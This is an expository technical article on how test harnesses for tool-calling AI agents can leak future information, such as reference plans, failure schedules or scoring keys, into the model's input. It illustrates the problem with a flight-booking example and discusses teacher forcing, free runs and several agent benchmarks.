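# Preventing future-information leakage in step-by-step evaluation of tool-calling AI agents

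## How a tool-calling agent is tested, and what counts as future information

A tool-calling agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a flight search, a database or an email program. It makes a call, reads the result and decides what to call next. Researchers test such agents on tasks of several steps, and some tests include a failure partway through, because in real use services go down and searches come back empty. These tests are meant to assess dynamic replanning, which means choosing a new course of action during a run based on the results so far.

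Such a test works only if the agent learns of the trouble the way it would in real use. The program that runs the test holds far more information than the agent would have then, which may include a recorded correct solution (the reference plan), the list of failures it is about to inject and the scoring key. If any of this reaches the model early, through the prompt, the record of past steps or the tools, future information has leaked into the run. A good score may then reflect the leaked information more than the agent's ability.

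### The loop and the program around it

A run starts with a request $q$ and a set of tools with their descriptions. At step $t$ the model picks an action $a_t$, normally one tool call with its arguments. The tool returns an observation $o_t$, which can be data or an error message. The history $h_{t-1} = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$ holds the calls made before step $t$ and their observations, and it is empty at the start. The model's policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the request and the history:

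$$a_t \sim \pi(q, h_{t-1})$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". Language models usually sample their output, so the same input can produce different calls on different occasions.

A second program, the harness, handles the bookkeeping. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures: one builds the model's context, one executes the action and collects the observation, and one decides when to stop. The first matters most for leakage because it assembles $c_t$, the text the model receives at step $t$. The formula above describes the run correctly only if $c_t$ contains the request, the tool descriptions, the history and fixed instructions, and nothing else. In practice, other material does get in. *HarnessBridge* (2026) lists harness reminders alongside tool calls and their results as part of an ordinary history, and a reminder can contain anything its programmer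 puts in it.

*Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple version of the loop. Its harness runs each valid call, appends the output to the conversation and asks the model to continue, for up to eight turns. If a call is malformed, the harness returns a structured error message and continues the run, giving the model a chance to recover.

Small errors in the test harness change what a test measures. ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures that Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Tools Fail*, executed only the first call when a model wrote several in one reply, but stored the whole reply, so the model's history included calls that had never run. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports the fault and a repair that cuts off each stored reply after its first call. The fault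 leaked no future information, but it shows why the history should contain only executed calls.

A harness can also make the decisions that a test is meant to measure. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited a data-extraction benchmark whose harness itself handled retries, paging, removal of duplicates and final submission. Two leading models each scored 97.5 on it, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. Their rule is that a harness must leave to the model the decisions the benchmark claims to measure. Leakage can still spoil a test that follows this rule, since the model may make every choice while its input already contains the answer.

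*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), describes two scoring measures that are common in this literature. Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the model's next call matches the expected call. Task success measures whether the whole task ends in the right state or answer. The survey also describes tests that deliberately inject failures and record whether the agent retries, switches tools, explains the problem to the user or breaks down.

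### Planning the whole sequence, or one step at a time

The formula above describes an agent that plans one step ahead, reading the result of each call before choosing the next. Alternatively, the model can plan the whole sequence of calls from the request alone, which *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) denotes as $\mathcal{P} \sim \pi(q)$, with $\mathcal{P} = (a_1, \ldots, a_T)$. The harness then executes the plan without calling the model at each step.

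A plan fixed in this way has an obvious weakness, which Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PLAN-AND-ACT*, illustrate with web browsing. Asked to follow the top contributor of a software project, a planner cannot name that person before anyone has opened the contributors page. And if a keyword search returns nothing, an agent tied to its first plan may carry on with the next step regardless. Their remedy is to have the planner write a new plan after every step, and they call this dynamic replanning. Otani and colleagues use a cheaper variant in which the model plans again only when a call fails. After a failure at step $k$ it produces

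$$\mathcal{P}' \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_k, o_k).$$

The one-step agent needs no separate mechanism for replanning. The error message enters the history, and the agent may or may not take it into account when making the next call. A single definition of leakage can cover both kinds of agent because they may draw on the same past when they replan, even though they consult it at different times.

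### A flight that cannot be booked

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a flight, convert the price into euros, check it against a travel budget, book the flight, add it to a calendar and email a colleague. With working tools, this takes six calls. In the disrupted version, the booking tool is permanently unavailable by the time the agent reaches call 4. To continue, the agent must reserve a seat with one tool and pay for the reservation with another.

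| Call | Booking tool works | Booking tool gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find a flight | find a flight |
| 2 | convert the price | convert the price |
| 3 | check the budget | check the budget |
| 4 | book: confirmed | book: error, tool gone |
| 5 | add calendar entry | reserve a seat |
| 6 | send email | pay for the reservation |
| 7 | | add calendar entry |
| 8 | | send email |

The task is invented, but all of its parts appear in ToolMaze. ToolMaze has 270 simulated tools, including one for booking flights and one for sending email. Its permanent failures include error 410 with the message "Tool Permanently Removed", and in some of its tasks an agent can replace one tool with several smaller steps.

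The shortest successful run in the disrupted version takes eight calls, including the one that fails. Someone who knew about the failure beforehand could finish in seven by going straight to the reservation. But nothing in the first three observations gives the agent a reason to make two calls where one should be enough, and it learns that the booking tool is no longer available by trying it.

### The definition of leakage

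Call everything that lies outside the agent's control in a run its scenario: which tools will fail and when, what each tool would return to each call, and also the reference plan and the scoring key. Two scenarios are indistinguishable at step $t$ if they share the request and the tools offered to the agent, and if the calls made so far would have produced the same observations under both in real use. Write $c_t(\omega)$ for the model's input at step $t$ in scenario $\omega$. A harness is free of leakage if

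$$c_t(\omega) = c_t(\omega') \quad \text{whenever } \omega \text{ and } \omega' \text{ are indistinguishable at step } t.$$

If two runs have the same request, tools and past but different futures, the model must receive the same input in both. Any difference in that input is leakage, provided the comparison holds fixed any random numbers the harness uses. Forward-only execution is a way of running tests that aims to satisfy this condition.

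In the flight example, the two columns of the table are the same through the model's choice of call 4, so the model's first four inputs must match word for word. From step 5 the inputs should differ, because one history contains a confirmation and the other an error. A line reading "three of six steps correct" would break the condition even in a run without any failure, because it depends on a reference plan that the agent could not have seen, and a different plan might have changed the line.

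The "past" here means what happened, as a deployed tool would have reported it, which is broader than the text in the history. Suppose the budget tool in the test version adds a note that booking will fail. The two histories then differ from step 4 onwards, so someone who compared only runs with identical histories would miss the leak. The note counts as leakage because a real budget tool would not return it.

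The condition comes from stochastic programming, the branch of optimization that deals with decisions made in stages as uncertain facts become known. In *Scenarios and Policy Aggregation in Optimization under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar and Wets (1987) write $X_t(s)$ for the decision at time $t$ in scenario $s$. They require $X_t(s) = X_t(s')$ whenever $s$ and $s'$ cannot be distinguished using the information available at time $t$. At each time, they group indistinguishable scenarios into bundles, and the decision must be constant within a bundle. The two flight scenarios share a bundle through step 4 and separate at step 5. Rockafellar and Wets call a policy that meets the requirement "implementable" and describe this property as "logically inescapable", whereas a modeller may sometimes relax other constraints. The requirement is now usually called nonanticipativity. *Foundations of Multistage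 Stochastic Programming* (2021) gives the modern form, in which each decision must be a function of the values observed up to that stage.

Rockafellar and Wets constrain the decision, but the definition of leakage constrains the input because a language model samples its output, so two runs with identical inputs can produce different calls by chance. Identical inputs do guarantee that each possible call has the same probability in both runs. The seven-call route can therefore help detect leakage. A single agent that reserves a seat without trying to book does not prove leakage, since it may tend to use that tool anyway. But if agents with the same history do this more often in the disrupted version than in the undisrupted one, by more than chance would explain, information about the failure has reached them.

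Two related problems have similar names. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, so it precedes the run, whereas leakage happens during it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) also makes this distinction. In forecasting tests on events already settled, the leaked information is facts from after the forecast date rather than later steps in the agent's own run. For example, in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found such facts in updated web pages reached through date-filtered searches.

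### Hard cases

Some harnesses show the agent a plan before every call. In the one that Wang and colleagues built for their experiments, the model writes and revises the plan through a special tool, and the current version appears on every turn. Although the plan describes later steps, it leaks no future information, because the model wrote it from the request and the history. It would read the same whether or not the booking tool was about to become unavailable. The plan does leak future information if the harness corrects it, or ticks off its items by comparing them with the reference plan.

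It is harder to judge whether a request that lists the steps leaks future information. The flight request above names all six in order, and people do write such requests. Because the list is part of $q$, it is the same in both scenarios, so the definition does not count it as leakage. But it spares the agent most of the initial planning, so success in the undisrupted version is little evidence of that skill. ToolMaze's requests list the steps by design, since the language model that wrote them was instructed to cover every step of the recorded solution in order, without naming the tools. This does limited harm to a test of replanning as long as the request says "book" and doesn't mention reserving or paying. However, the definition takes the request as given, so test designers could add the detour by rewording the request only for the disrupted runs. To rule this out, they have to use the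 same request in both versions.

Much the same is true of documentation. Suppose the description of the booking tool ends with advice to reserve and then pay if booking is unavailable. This is not leakage, because real documentation often has such lines, a deployed agent could read them, and the line appears in both versions. But it makes the test easier, since the agent can look up a detour it would otherwise have to work out, so scores obtained with and without the line should not be compared. If the test designers add the advice only to tools they have chosen to fail, it does leak future information, because its presence predicts the failure.

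The last case is a general warning that tools may fail. This is true of any real system, and including the warning in every run is not leakage under the definition. Zhu and colleagues tested their models under two arrangements. In the first, all runs used the same standard prompt, which leaks nothing. In the second, by their description, a prompt beginning with the remark that tools "may occasionally fail or return unexpected data" replaced the standard one only in runs with an injected fault. At step 1, the history is empty and the request and tools are the same, but the input still depends on whether a fault is coming. That is leakage under the definition, though only of one bit, because the prompt doesn't reveal which tool will fail or when.

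It is hard to say how much that bit helps. A model's input covers only its own run and doesn't show that the other runs lack the warning. The prompt also included advice, such as that other combinations of tools might work and that the agent should stop and report if nothing does. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 39.5% of the tasks that had an openly reported permanent failure, the kind in the flight example, against 27% without it. The advice may account for most of that gain. The arrangement has another drawback, which is easier to overlook. A warned agent may start to treat sound results as unreliable or give up on tasks that were going well, and only runs with the warning but no fault would show this.

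## Later steps disclosed in the prompt

Test prompts disclose different amounts before the first call, from a general warning that tools may fail, which reveals very little, to the whole reference plan. The table shows five kinds of disclosure, from most to least revealing, as they would appear in the flight task if the test designers copied them from the six-call solution.

| The prompt contains | In the flight task | Left for the model |
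|---|---|---|
| the full plan | all six calls in order, with tool names | passing results from one call to the next |
| a list of subgoals | flight found, price in euros, budget checked, ticket booked, calendar updated, colleague informed | choosing tools and arguments |
| one subtask at a time | before call 4, only "book the flight" | choosing a tool and arguments for that subtask |
| only the tools needed | six tools in random order | the order and the arguments |
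| the number of steps | "this task takes six calls" | nearly everything except when to stop |

The harm to a replanning test depends mainly on which solution the designers copied into the prompt. The six-call solution contains nothing about the failure. An agent given this solution knows a correct path it should have worked out for itself, which is leakage under the definition, but it still meets the error at call 4 and has to find a way around it. If the designers instead copy the solution to the disrupted version, step 4 reads "reserve a seat" and the agent never tries the booking tool. The run then looks like successful replanning even though the agent only followed instructions.

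### The full plan

Some researchers supply a full plan on purpose. In *LERa*, Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues (2025) tested a module that uses a model that can read camera images to repair a robot's plan after a failed step. To keep planning mistakes out of the results, they gave their simulated robots ground-truth plans, which reach the goal as long as nothing unexpected happens. They then changed the scene, for instance by leaving a microwave door open so that the step "open the microwave" fails. After a failure, the module receives the camera image, the failed step, the original instruction and the current plan, and writes a new plan.

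In one household simulator, half of the tasks had such a change. Robots that never revised the plan completed every unchanged task and none of the changed ones, or 50% overall. With the repair module, they completed 94%. Since the plans were correct for the unchanged scenes, the extra 44 points must come from repairs to about 88% of the changed tasks. In ALFRED, a more complex simulator, the module raised success from 33% to 50% on one set of tasks and from 32% to 54% on another.

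These figures measure how well the module repairs a sound plan, which is easier than working out a new one. In the microwave case, the new plan can be the old one with a step removed. An agent that had the six-call flight plan would likewise know that the calendar entry and the email came next, and would need to replace only one line. The simulated robots also had a perfect checker to report each failure. When Pchelintsev and colleagues used a checker that was wrong 15% of the time, success on the first ALFRED set fell from 50% to 22%.

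They also ran 18 trials on a real robot arm, where a language model wrote the initial plan, and the module replanned successfully in 15 of them. In one trial, the plan included picking up an apple that was really a pear, and the module dropped that step after the robot failed to lift it. The sample is small, but these trials tested whether the module can recover from a plan that was wrong from the start, which the simulations could not test.

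A plan can also leak through feedback on the agent's draft. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), the tested model drafts a plan, a critic model (Gemini 3 Pro) returns a grade, error labels and an explanation, and the tested model revises its draft before acting. The critic works under an anti-leak instruction. Revision raised the tested models' reward on τ²-bench, a tool-use benchmark, by 0.03 to 0.07. If a critic can see the reference solution, the agent can tell from the grade alone whether its draft is on the right path, however carefully the critic words its explanation. It is safer to give the critic only the information the agent has.

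### Subgoals and single subtasks

A subgoal states a result without specifying how to reach it. "Ticket booked" could be achieved with the booking tool or by a detour through a reservation and a payment. A list of subgoals copied from the six-call solution therefore doesn't help the agent find the detour, unless it includes one like "Seat reserved".

A harness that gives the agent one subtask at a time reveals less about later steps at any moment. However, it also decides what the agent does next, which is a large part of replanning. If the harness moves on to "add a calendar entry" after the booking error, the agent has no chance to make the two extra calls.

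Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a strict version of this arrangement in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* to compare different descriptions of the same tools. They first split each query into subtasks that need at most one tool. For each subtask, the agent, GPT-4.1, selects exactly one tool and is instructed not to consider future steps. It then writes the arguments and processes the result, which becomes context for the next subtask. GPT-4.1 also produced the answer key by deciding whether each subtask needed a tool and which one. The researchers checked 100 of these labels by hand and found that 96 were correct.

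Guo and colleagues took the splitting step from an earlier method called DRAFT. In describing the protocol, they say that the step works from the query, but not which model or person carries it out. A split made from the query alone leaks nothing, but unless the tested agent made the split itself, it has had outside help with its planning. The answer key follows the same split, so the agent also receives the outline of the key one item at a time.

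Tool descriptions can still be compared fairly, because the model gets the same help with each one. But the scores are not evidence that GPT-4.1 could have split the queries unaided. The protocol also could not test the flight detour, which needs two calls for a single subtask.

If the splitter can see the reference solution, the subtasks do leak it. To produce training data, the pipeline in *D-CORE* (2026) prompts a model to split queries with the reference solution in view, and the paper calls the reference "the most critical factor" in getting good splits. This is ordinary practice in training, but in a test, subtasks written this way would give the agent the structure of the solution in plain language.

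Agents can also split tasks into subtasks themselves. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that first turns each request into an ordered list of subtasks, so a bad split counts against the system being tested. In *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), the Minecraft agent's planner receives no subtask sequence or expert route. It picks each subtask from a menu of types, based on the goal and the current situation. The menu gives conditions for success and failure for each type, but it describes only what the agent's controller can do in general, not how a particular task will unfold.

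### Tool lists and step counts

A list of exactly the tools needed is a weaker disclosure than a plan, but it still narrows the choice a great deal. Suppose the flight prompt lists only the six tools, and the solution uses each of them once. Take a program that cannot read the request and picks at random among the tools not yet used. If its past calls were all correct, its average chance of picking the right next tool is

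$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{2}+1\right)\approx 41\%.$$

With four more tools on the list, this falls to about 14%.

Anantha, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *ProTIP*, built planners with this advantage to find out how well a planner could do if tool search were perfect. They trained a small language model to predict the next call, using data from ToolBench, a collection of requests and some 16,000 tools. At every step, the prompt of these "oracle" planners listed exactly the tools that the whole plan needed, in random order. Plans had about three subtasks on average and never more than six, so the length of the list also roughly indicated the number of steps. Anantha and colleagues describe training on such prompts as "closely resembling a memorization task". A second group of oracle planners saw the same tools mixed with random ones,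 for a total of ten. The table shows how often each planner chose the right tool, with and without the earlier steps in its prompt.

| Tools in the prompt | Without earlier steps | With earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| candidates found by the ProTIP search method | 19.8% | 36.5% |
| needed tools plus random ones | 44.6% | 77.5% |
| needed tools only | 46.6% | 80.3% |

Removing the random tools raised accuracy by only two to three points, although the share of outputs that matched the reference exactly rose from 18% to 40% when the prompt included earlier steps. The difference between the oracle planners and the one that relied on search is much larger, partly because search sometimes missed a needed tool. Anantha and colleagues also point out that random tools look nothing like the right one, whereas a search returns tools that resemble it. Padding a list with random tools therefore does little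 to hide the right one, so the added tools have to be plausible choices.

Later benchmarks have gone further. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) pads each tool list to a set size with distractors that are either unrelated to the right tools or easily confused with them, so the list's length does not show how many tools the task needs. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) attaches ten distractor servers to every task, which adds more than 100 tools.

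Another option is to test with and without the disclosure. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor et al., 2025) simulates a software company with over 18,000 tools and marks a small sufficient set for each task. Compared with agents using a web browser, agents given this set scored 13.8 points higher on average, and agents that had to search for their tools scored 5.4 points higher. Giving agents the set instead of having them search therefore raised scores by about 8 points on average, though it made almost no difference for GPT-5, the strongest model tested.

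A short tool list that is the same in both versions of a task does not count as leakage, but it can still spoil a test of replanning. The flight task needs eight tools for a detour to be available, and the request mentions a use for only six of them. If the list contains exactly those eight, an agent whose booking call has failed can find the detour by elimination, because only the reservation and payment tools are left. Adding forty other travel and office tools means the agent has to recognise that reserving and then paying achieves the same result as booking.

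The number of steps is the smallest of the five disclosures, but it can still reveal a coming failure. If the prompt gives the length of the shortest successful run, the undisrupted version contains "six calls" and the disrupted version contains "eight calls", so the two inputs differ before the agent has done anything. Giving "six calls" in both versions removes that difference, but the figure becomes wrong once the booking fails and may discourage the agent from making the extra calls. A single generous limit for every task avoids both problems. ToolMaze, for example, allows 25 steps in every run, regardless of the solution's length.

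### ToolMaze's rule for writing requests

The user's request can also disclose later steps. ToolMaze's requests list the steps in order without naming tools. The language model that writes them receives the recorded calls one by one and must check that its request covers each call. If the solution has $N$ steps, the request must contain at least $N$ actions. Where one step uses the result of another, the request must connect them with words such as "then" or "after that".

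A second language model then tries to reconstruct, from the request alone, how the tools depend on one another, and Zhu and colleagues keep the task only if the reconstruction matches the original. A language model has therefore already recovered the structure of the normal path from every request in the benchmark. The agent's instructions also require it to complete every subtask in the request, which makes the request very close to a list of subgoals.

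The rule is reasonable because ToolMaze compares each run with a fixed set of valid solutions, and a vague request might lead an agent to take a sensible action that the scoring would reject. The rule also keeps the recovery path out of the request, which follows one recorded solution. The alternatives are in separate groups of interchangeable tools that the agent has to discover for itself. Each task uses the same request with and without a failure. Some requests disclose more than others because the rule lets a request imply a step. In one example, the user asks for Apple's share price and mentions an account in euros, but never asks for a conversion.

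However, the list still helps the agent after a failure. An agent whose booking tool fails can see in the request which item is unfinished and which ones follow, so it only has to find another way to complete that item. If the request were instead "get me to Tuesday's meeting in Vienna for under 300 euros" and the booking failed, the agent would have to consider what the user needs, and a train might do. ToolMaze therefore measures whether agents can find another way to complete a named step. It is a much weaker measure of replanning towards a goal that the user has described only loosely.

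Other benchmarks show that a request need not list the steps. In MCP-Bench, Wang and colleagues rewrite each task as a conversational request without tool names or steps. Only the language model that scores the run receives the original wording and an analysis of how the tools depend on one another. This keeps the plan out of the prompt, but the scores then depend partly on a model's judgement. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) also keeps its instructions vague, but leaves the missing details for the agent to find in its working environment. For example, an instruction may omit the format of a database entry when existing entries show it. Each task still has a fixed correct result. Running ToolMaze's tasks with both a detailed and a vague request would show how much of an agent's recovery depends on having the steps listed.

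### When it is legitimate to supply the plan

If a test is meant to measure only execution, supplying the plan is good design. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. They argue that people often mistake failures of execution for failures of reasoning. To test execution alone, they gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words were the plan, and the dictionary held all the knowledge needed.

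Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs once the task reached 15 turns. Because the prompt supplied the plan, poor planning cannot explain these failures, which point to execution instead. Models that reason before answering did far better, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, but these results don't show whether the models could have made the plan themselves.

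The two kinds of score can differ widely. Suppose an agent makes a workable plan in 70% of tasks and carries out workable plans correctly in 80% of cases. It will score 80% if the test supplies the plan and about $0.7 \times 0.8 = 56\%$ if it does not. Reporting the first figure as the agent's ability to complete tasks would overstate that ability by 24 percentage points. Evaluators who run both tests can estimate planning ability by dividing the second score by the first. The estimate assumes that the agent carries out its own plans as well as supplied ones, which may not be true.

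The same reasoning applies to replanning. Suppose a test gives the agent a plan for the undisrupted task, worded the same whether or not a failure is coming. The results can support the claim that the agent repairs a sound plan when something goes wrong, but not that it would recover equally well from its own plan, which may already contain mistakes. If the supplied plan includes the steps for working around the failure, the test supports no claim about replanning.

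## Correct past steps supplied by the test

Even when the prompt contains no plan, the history can reveal much of the solution if the harness fills it with calls from the reference plan instead of the calls the model chose. Many benchmarks do this because it makes each decision easy to score, but the score then measures how well the model continues from correct past steps rather than from its own.

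### Teacher forcing and free-running

In teacher forcing, the harness prompts the model for call 1 and compares the output with the reference plan. It then adds the reference call and its recorded result to the history, regardless of the model's output, and prompts for call 2. It repeats this to the end of the reference plan. A model that gets call 1 wrong loses a point but receives the same history for call 2 as if it had been right.

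Free-running is the ordinary loop, in which the history contains the model's own calls and their actual results. An agent that picks the wrong flight at call 1 will convert the wrong price at call 2 unless it notices the mistake and searches again.

Write $h^*_{t-1}$ for the history made of reference calls and their results. The two regimes are then

$$\text{teacher forcing: } a_t \sim \pi(q, h^*_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{free-running: } a_t \sim \pi(q, h_{t-1}).$$

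The model's input is the same in both at step 1 and stays the same as long as the model reproduces the reference calls and the tools return the recorded results.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, gave an early formula for this kind of test. They worked with ToolBench and called their method static evaluation:

$$\hat{r}_t, \hat{a}_t = \text{Agent}(\tau^*_{<t})$$

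Here $\tau^*_{<t}$ is the annotated run up to step $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the action the agent proposes and $\hat{r}_t$ is the short rationale it writes first. The evaluators compare both with the annotation without running any tools. ToolBench's tools were live web services, which could block a connection, break down or run out of quota. In a live test, a fault at one step could spoil all the later ones, and two models tested on different days might face different faults. Static evaluation removes this source of unfairness. Shen and colleagues used both methods and describe static evaluation as a complement to live testing.

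In the static test, ChatGPT and GPT-4 performed about equally, each matching the reference action at 55% to 59% of steps. On the live services, working one step at a time, GPT-4 completed 57% of tasks and ChatGPT 40%. One possible reason for the difference is that the static test supplies the correct past steps. Another is that static scores also reward similarity to the recorded solutions, which the paper attributes to ChatGPT in one place and to GPT-4 in another. If ChatGPT produced them, it had an advantage in matching them.

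### What a correct past gives away

If a harness uses teacher forcing to test call 5 of the disrupted flight task, the model's input depends on which solution the designers recorded.

| Recorded solution | Last step in the history | Reference call 5 | What call 5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| six calls, made while the booking tool worked | book: confirmed | add calendar entry | nothing about the failure |
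| seven calls, made by someone who knew of the failure | reserve a seat: reserved | pay for the reservation | finishing the detour |
| eight calls, including the failed attempt | book: error, tool gone | reserve a seat | finding the detour |

Only the eight-call solution tests replanning, and only at call 5. By call 6, the history already contains the first recovery call, "reserve a seat", and paying is the obvious next move. Running on its own, an agent might respond to the error by retrying the booking tool until it ran out of steps. Under teacher forcing, the same agent gets call 5 wrong, but the harness then supplies the correct call and the agent may well get the rest right. Its step accuracy would then be 87.5% (seven of eight calls) on a task it could not have completed.

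At call 5, the model still has more help than it would in real use, because the first three calls in the reference history are guaranteed to be correct. In a free run, an agent might have chosen a flight on the wrong day or misread the budget, and when the booking failed it would have to consider whether one of its own earlier mistakes was the cause. The model benefits from the reference history even if it doesn't know where the history came from, because the flight number and price it needs to copy are correct.

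Teacher forcing also violates the formal condition for a leak-free harness. A task may have two valid reference plans that differ in whether the budget check comes before the price conversion. Even if an agent makes the same calls in tests built from the two plans, and the tools would respond identically, its history differs between the tests because it follows the recorded plan. The model's input therefore depends on the reference plan, which a deployed agent would not have.

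A long correct history may also serve as a set of worked examples. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) cut 109 human-written conversations at every point where the agent called a tool and asked models for the next call. One model, Llama 3.1 405B, appeared to do better in longer conversations, and the researchers suggest that it was learning from the earlier correct calls. They did not test this by giving the model its own history instead.

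A harness can also leak information by leaving things out of the input. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan et al., 2026) tested Qwen models on chains of up to 16 table operations, such as sorting and filtering. One version of the prompt showed the contents of every table made so far, while a compact version showed only the tables that the correct next operation would use. An 8-billion-parameter model with no training on these tasks completed none of the twenty 16-step tasks with the full prompt and 16 of them with the compact one.

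Shorter prompts may help on their own, but choosing which tables to hide required knowing the next step. Nie and colleagues therefore also tried keeping only the two newest tables, which doesn't require that knowledge. With the compact prompt, a smaller model trained on four-step tasks completed 18 of 20 tasks with 16 steps. With only the two newest tables, it completed none of 20 in one set and four of 20 in another. Much of the benefit thus seems to come from using knowledge of the next step to choose the tables, and Nie and colleagues call the compact version an assisted test.

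### From step accuracy to task success

For a single task, teacher-forced results do have an exact relation to free runs. A free run that has matched the reference so far has the reference history. If the tools return the recorded results, the probability that a free run reproduces the whole reference solution $a^*_1, \ldots, a^*_T$ is therefore

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a^*_t \mid q, h^*_{t-1}).$$

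Alkhouli and colleagues score chains of calls in this way, multiplying the scores of the individual calls. If every step has the same probability $p$ of being correct, the product over $T$ steps is $p^T$. An agent with 95% step accuracy completes $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of ten-step tasks, and one with 90% completes about 35%. These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent and that a single error makes the task fail.

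Recovery raises the result. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors in time. Its success rate becomes

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^T.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.5$, this is again 60%, so an agent that errs twice as often but repairs half its errors does as well as one that repairs none. Teacher forcing provides no estimate of $r$, because the harness removes each error before the agent can repair it.

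An agent that makes mistakes when the test supplies correct past steps can still complete the task when it runs freely. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, an untuned 27-billion-parameter model made at least one mistake in each of 20 tasks, all 16 steps long, when the harness restored the correct state before each decision. It completed 16 of the 20 tasks when it ran freely. It made rejected calls in every free run, but each rejection came with an error message, and the model was allowed twice as many calls as it needed. Recovery was unusually easy because a rejected call changed nothing and the prompt offered only two operations, so the model could usually try the other one. By contrast, an agent that books the wrong flight gets a confirmation, and then has to discover the mistake and cancel. *LUMINA* (2026) also measures step accuracy separately from task success, partly because retries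 can make up for wrong steps.

If errors are not independent, the same step accuracy can produce very different success rates. For example, 100 ten-step tasks with 50 wrong steps in total have 95% step accuracy. Suppose a single wrong step fails a task. If the errors fall in 50 different tasks, half of the tasks succeed, but if they fill every step of five tasks, 95% succeed. If errors are independent, about 60% succeed, which is near the lower end of this range. In *CONFETTI*, Amazon's Nova Pro scored about 41% on single calls. With independent errors, it would score at most 7% on chains of three or more calls, but it scored 17.7%. Its errors probably clustered in certain conversations, though only 47 turns had chains that long.

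Errors can also cluster within a run when an agent repeats itself. Nie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on compact prompts and tested it on full ones. From a correct state, it chose correctly 42% of the time. If each call had independently had a 42% chance of being correct, the agent would have made the 16 correct calls it needed within its 32-call limit in about 23% of runs. Instead, it completed none of its 50 runs and used all 32 calls in each.

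Better step accuracy can accompany worse task success. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues trained two versions of a model for ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, and tested both on the same 30 tasks. The version trained on short and long tasks matched the reference action 82% of the time, compared with 70% for the version trained only on short tasks. But it completed 27 of 90 runs, while the version trained only on short tasks completed 46.

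### TRACER under both regimes

*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of the same name with teacher forcing and in free runs. The system shortens the list of tools that a model sees before each call. It stores the call sequences of past successful runs in a tree. At each step, it finds the branch that matches the calls made so far. It then ranks the tools that came next in past runs by how often they occurred and how closely the current conversation resembles the earlier ones. The model chooses from the top few. When no branch matches, TRACER compares the conversation with the tools' descriptions instead.

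The main test environment covers customer service in retail and telecoms and has 128 tools. In the free runs, the harness passes the model's reasoning as well as its calls to later steps. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

| Regime and measure | All 128 tools | TRACER, 5 tools | TRACER, 30 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing: reference tool chosen | 57.2–57.5% | 61.9% | 59.0% |
| Free-running: task completed | 58.2% | 55.3% | 58.3% |

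The rows measure different things, so the useful comparisons are within each row. With five tools, TRACER raised tool selection by 4.7 points under teacher forcing, but in free runs it did worse than the full list and matched it only at 30 tools. Kher and colleagues also varied the size of the full tool list. GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks with TRACER than without it in eight of the 12 combinations they tried.

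They trace the difference to early mistakes. One wrong call can put the agent on a sequence that no past run followed, so the tree has no matching branch. The share of steps without a matching branch rose from 12.7% under teacher forcing to 36.7% in free runs. In the teacher-forced test, GPT-5.4's accuracy on such steps was about 43 points below its average. The reference histories, like the tree, came from successful runs, so teacher forcing kept TRACER on sequences similar to those in the tree.

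The smaller GPT-5.4-mini showed the opposite pattern. With TRACER, its tool selection improved by at most four points under teacher forcing, but its success in free runs rose by 14 to 15 points. Teacher forcing can therefore understate a method's benefit as well as overstate it, so its results cannot replace those of free runs.

At 44% of the real retail steps, TRACER's reference history included reasoning by the model that made the recording. A line such as "I'll look up the order, then cancel it" would reveal the next call, so a harness that replays a history should at least remove the reasoning.

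TRACER's free runs also leak future information. A run ends when the grader confirms that the task is complete, or after 20 steps. The grader compares the database with the state that the reference calls would produce, and for tasks that change nothing it checks that the agent made the necessary look-ups. Kher and colleagues acknowledge that the agent "never judges for itself that it is done". In the flight task, the run would end as soon as the email went out, so an agent that was about to book a second flight would pass. If the agent had forgotten the email, the harness would prompt it for another call, which hints that something is missing. This is leakage under the definition because whether the run continues depends on the scoring key, even though the agent made every call in the history itself.

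Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, found a wider gap between the two regimes. They trained four small models on customer-support conversations. When each turn followed a correct history, training raised the average share of turns that a judge model accepted from 28.5% to 47.7%. When the models had to continue from their own output, the best one completed eight of the 77 workflows that needed tools. The judge, which also checked for policy violations and missing information, accepted no workflow from any model.

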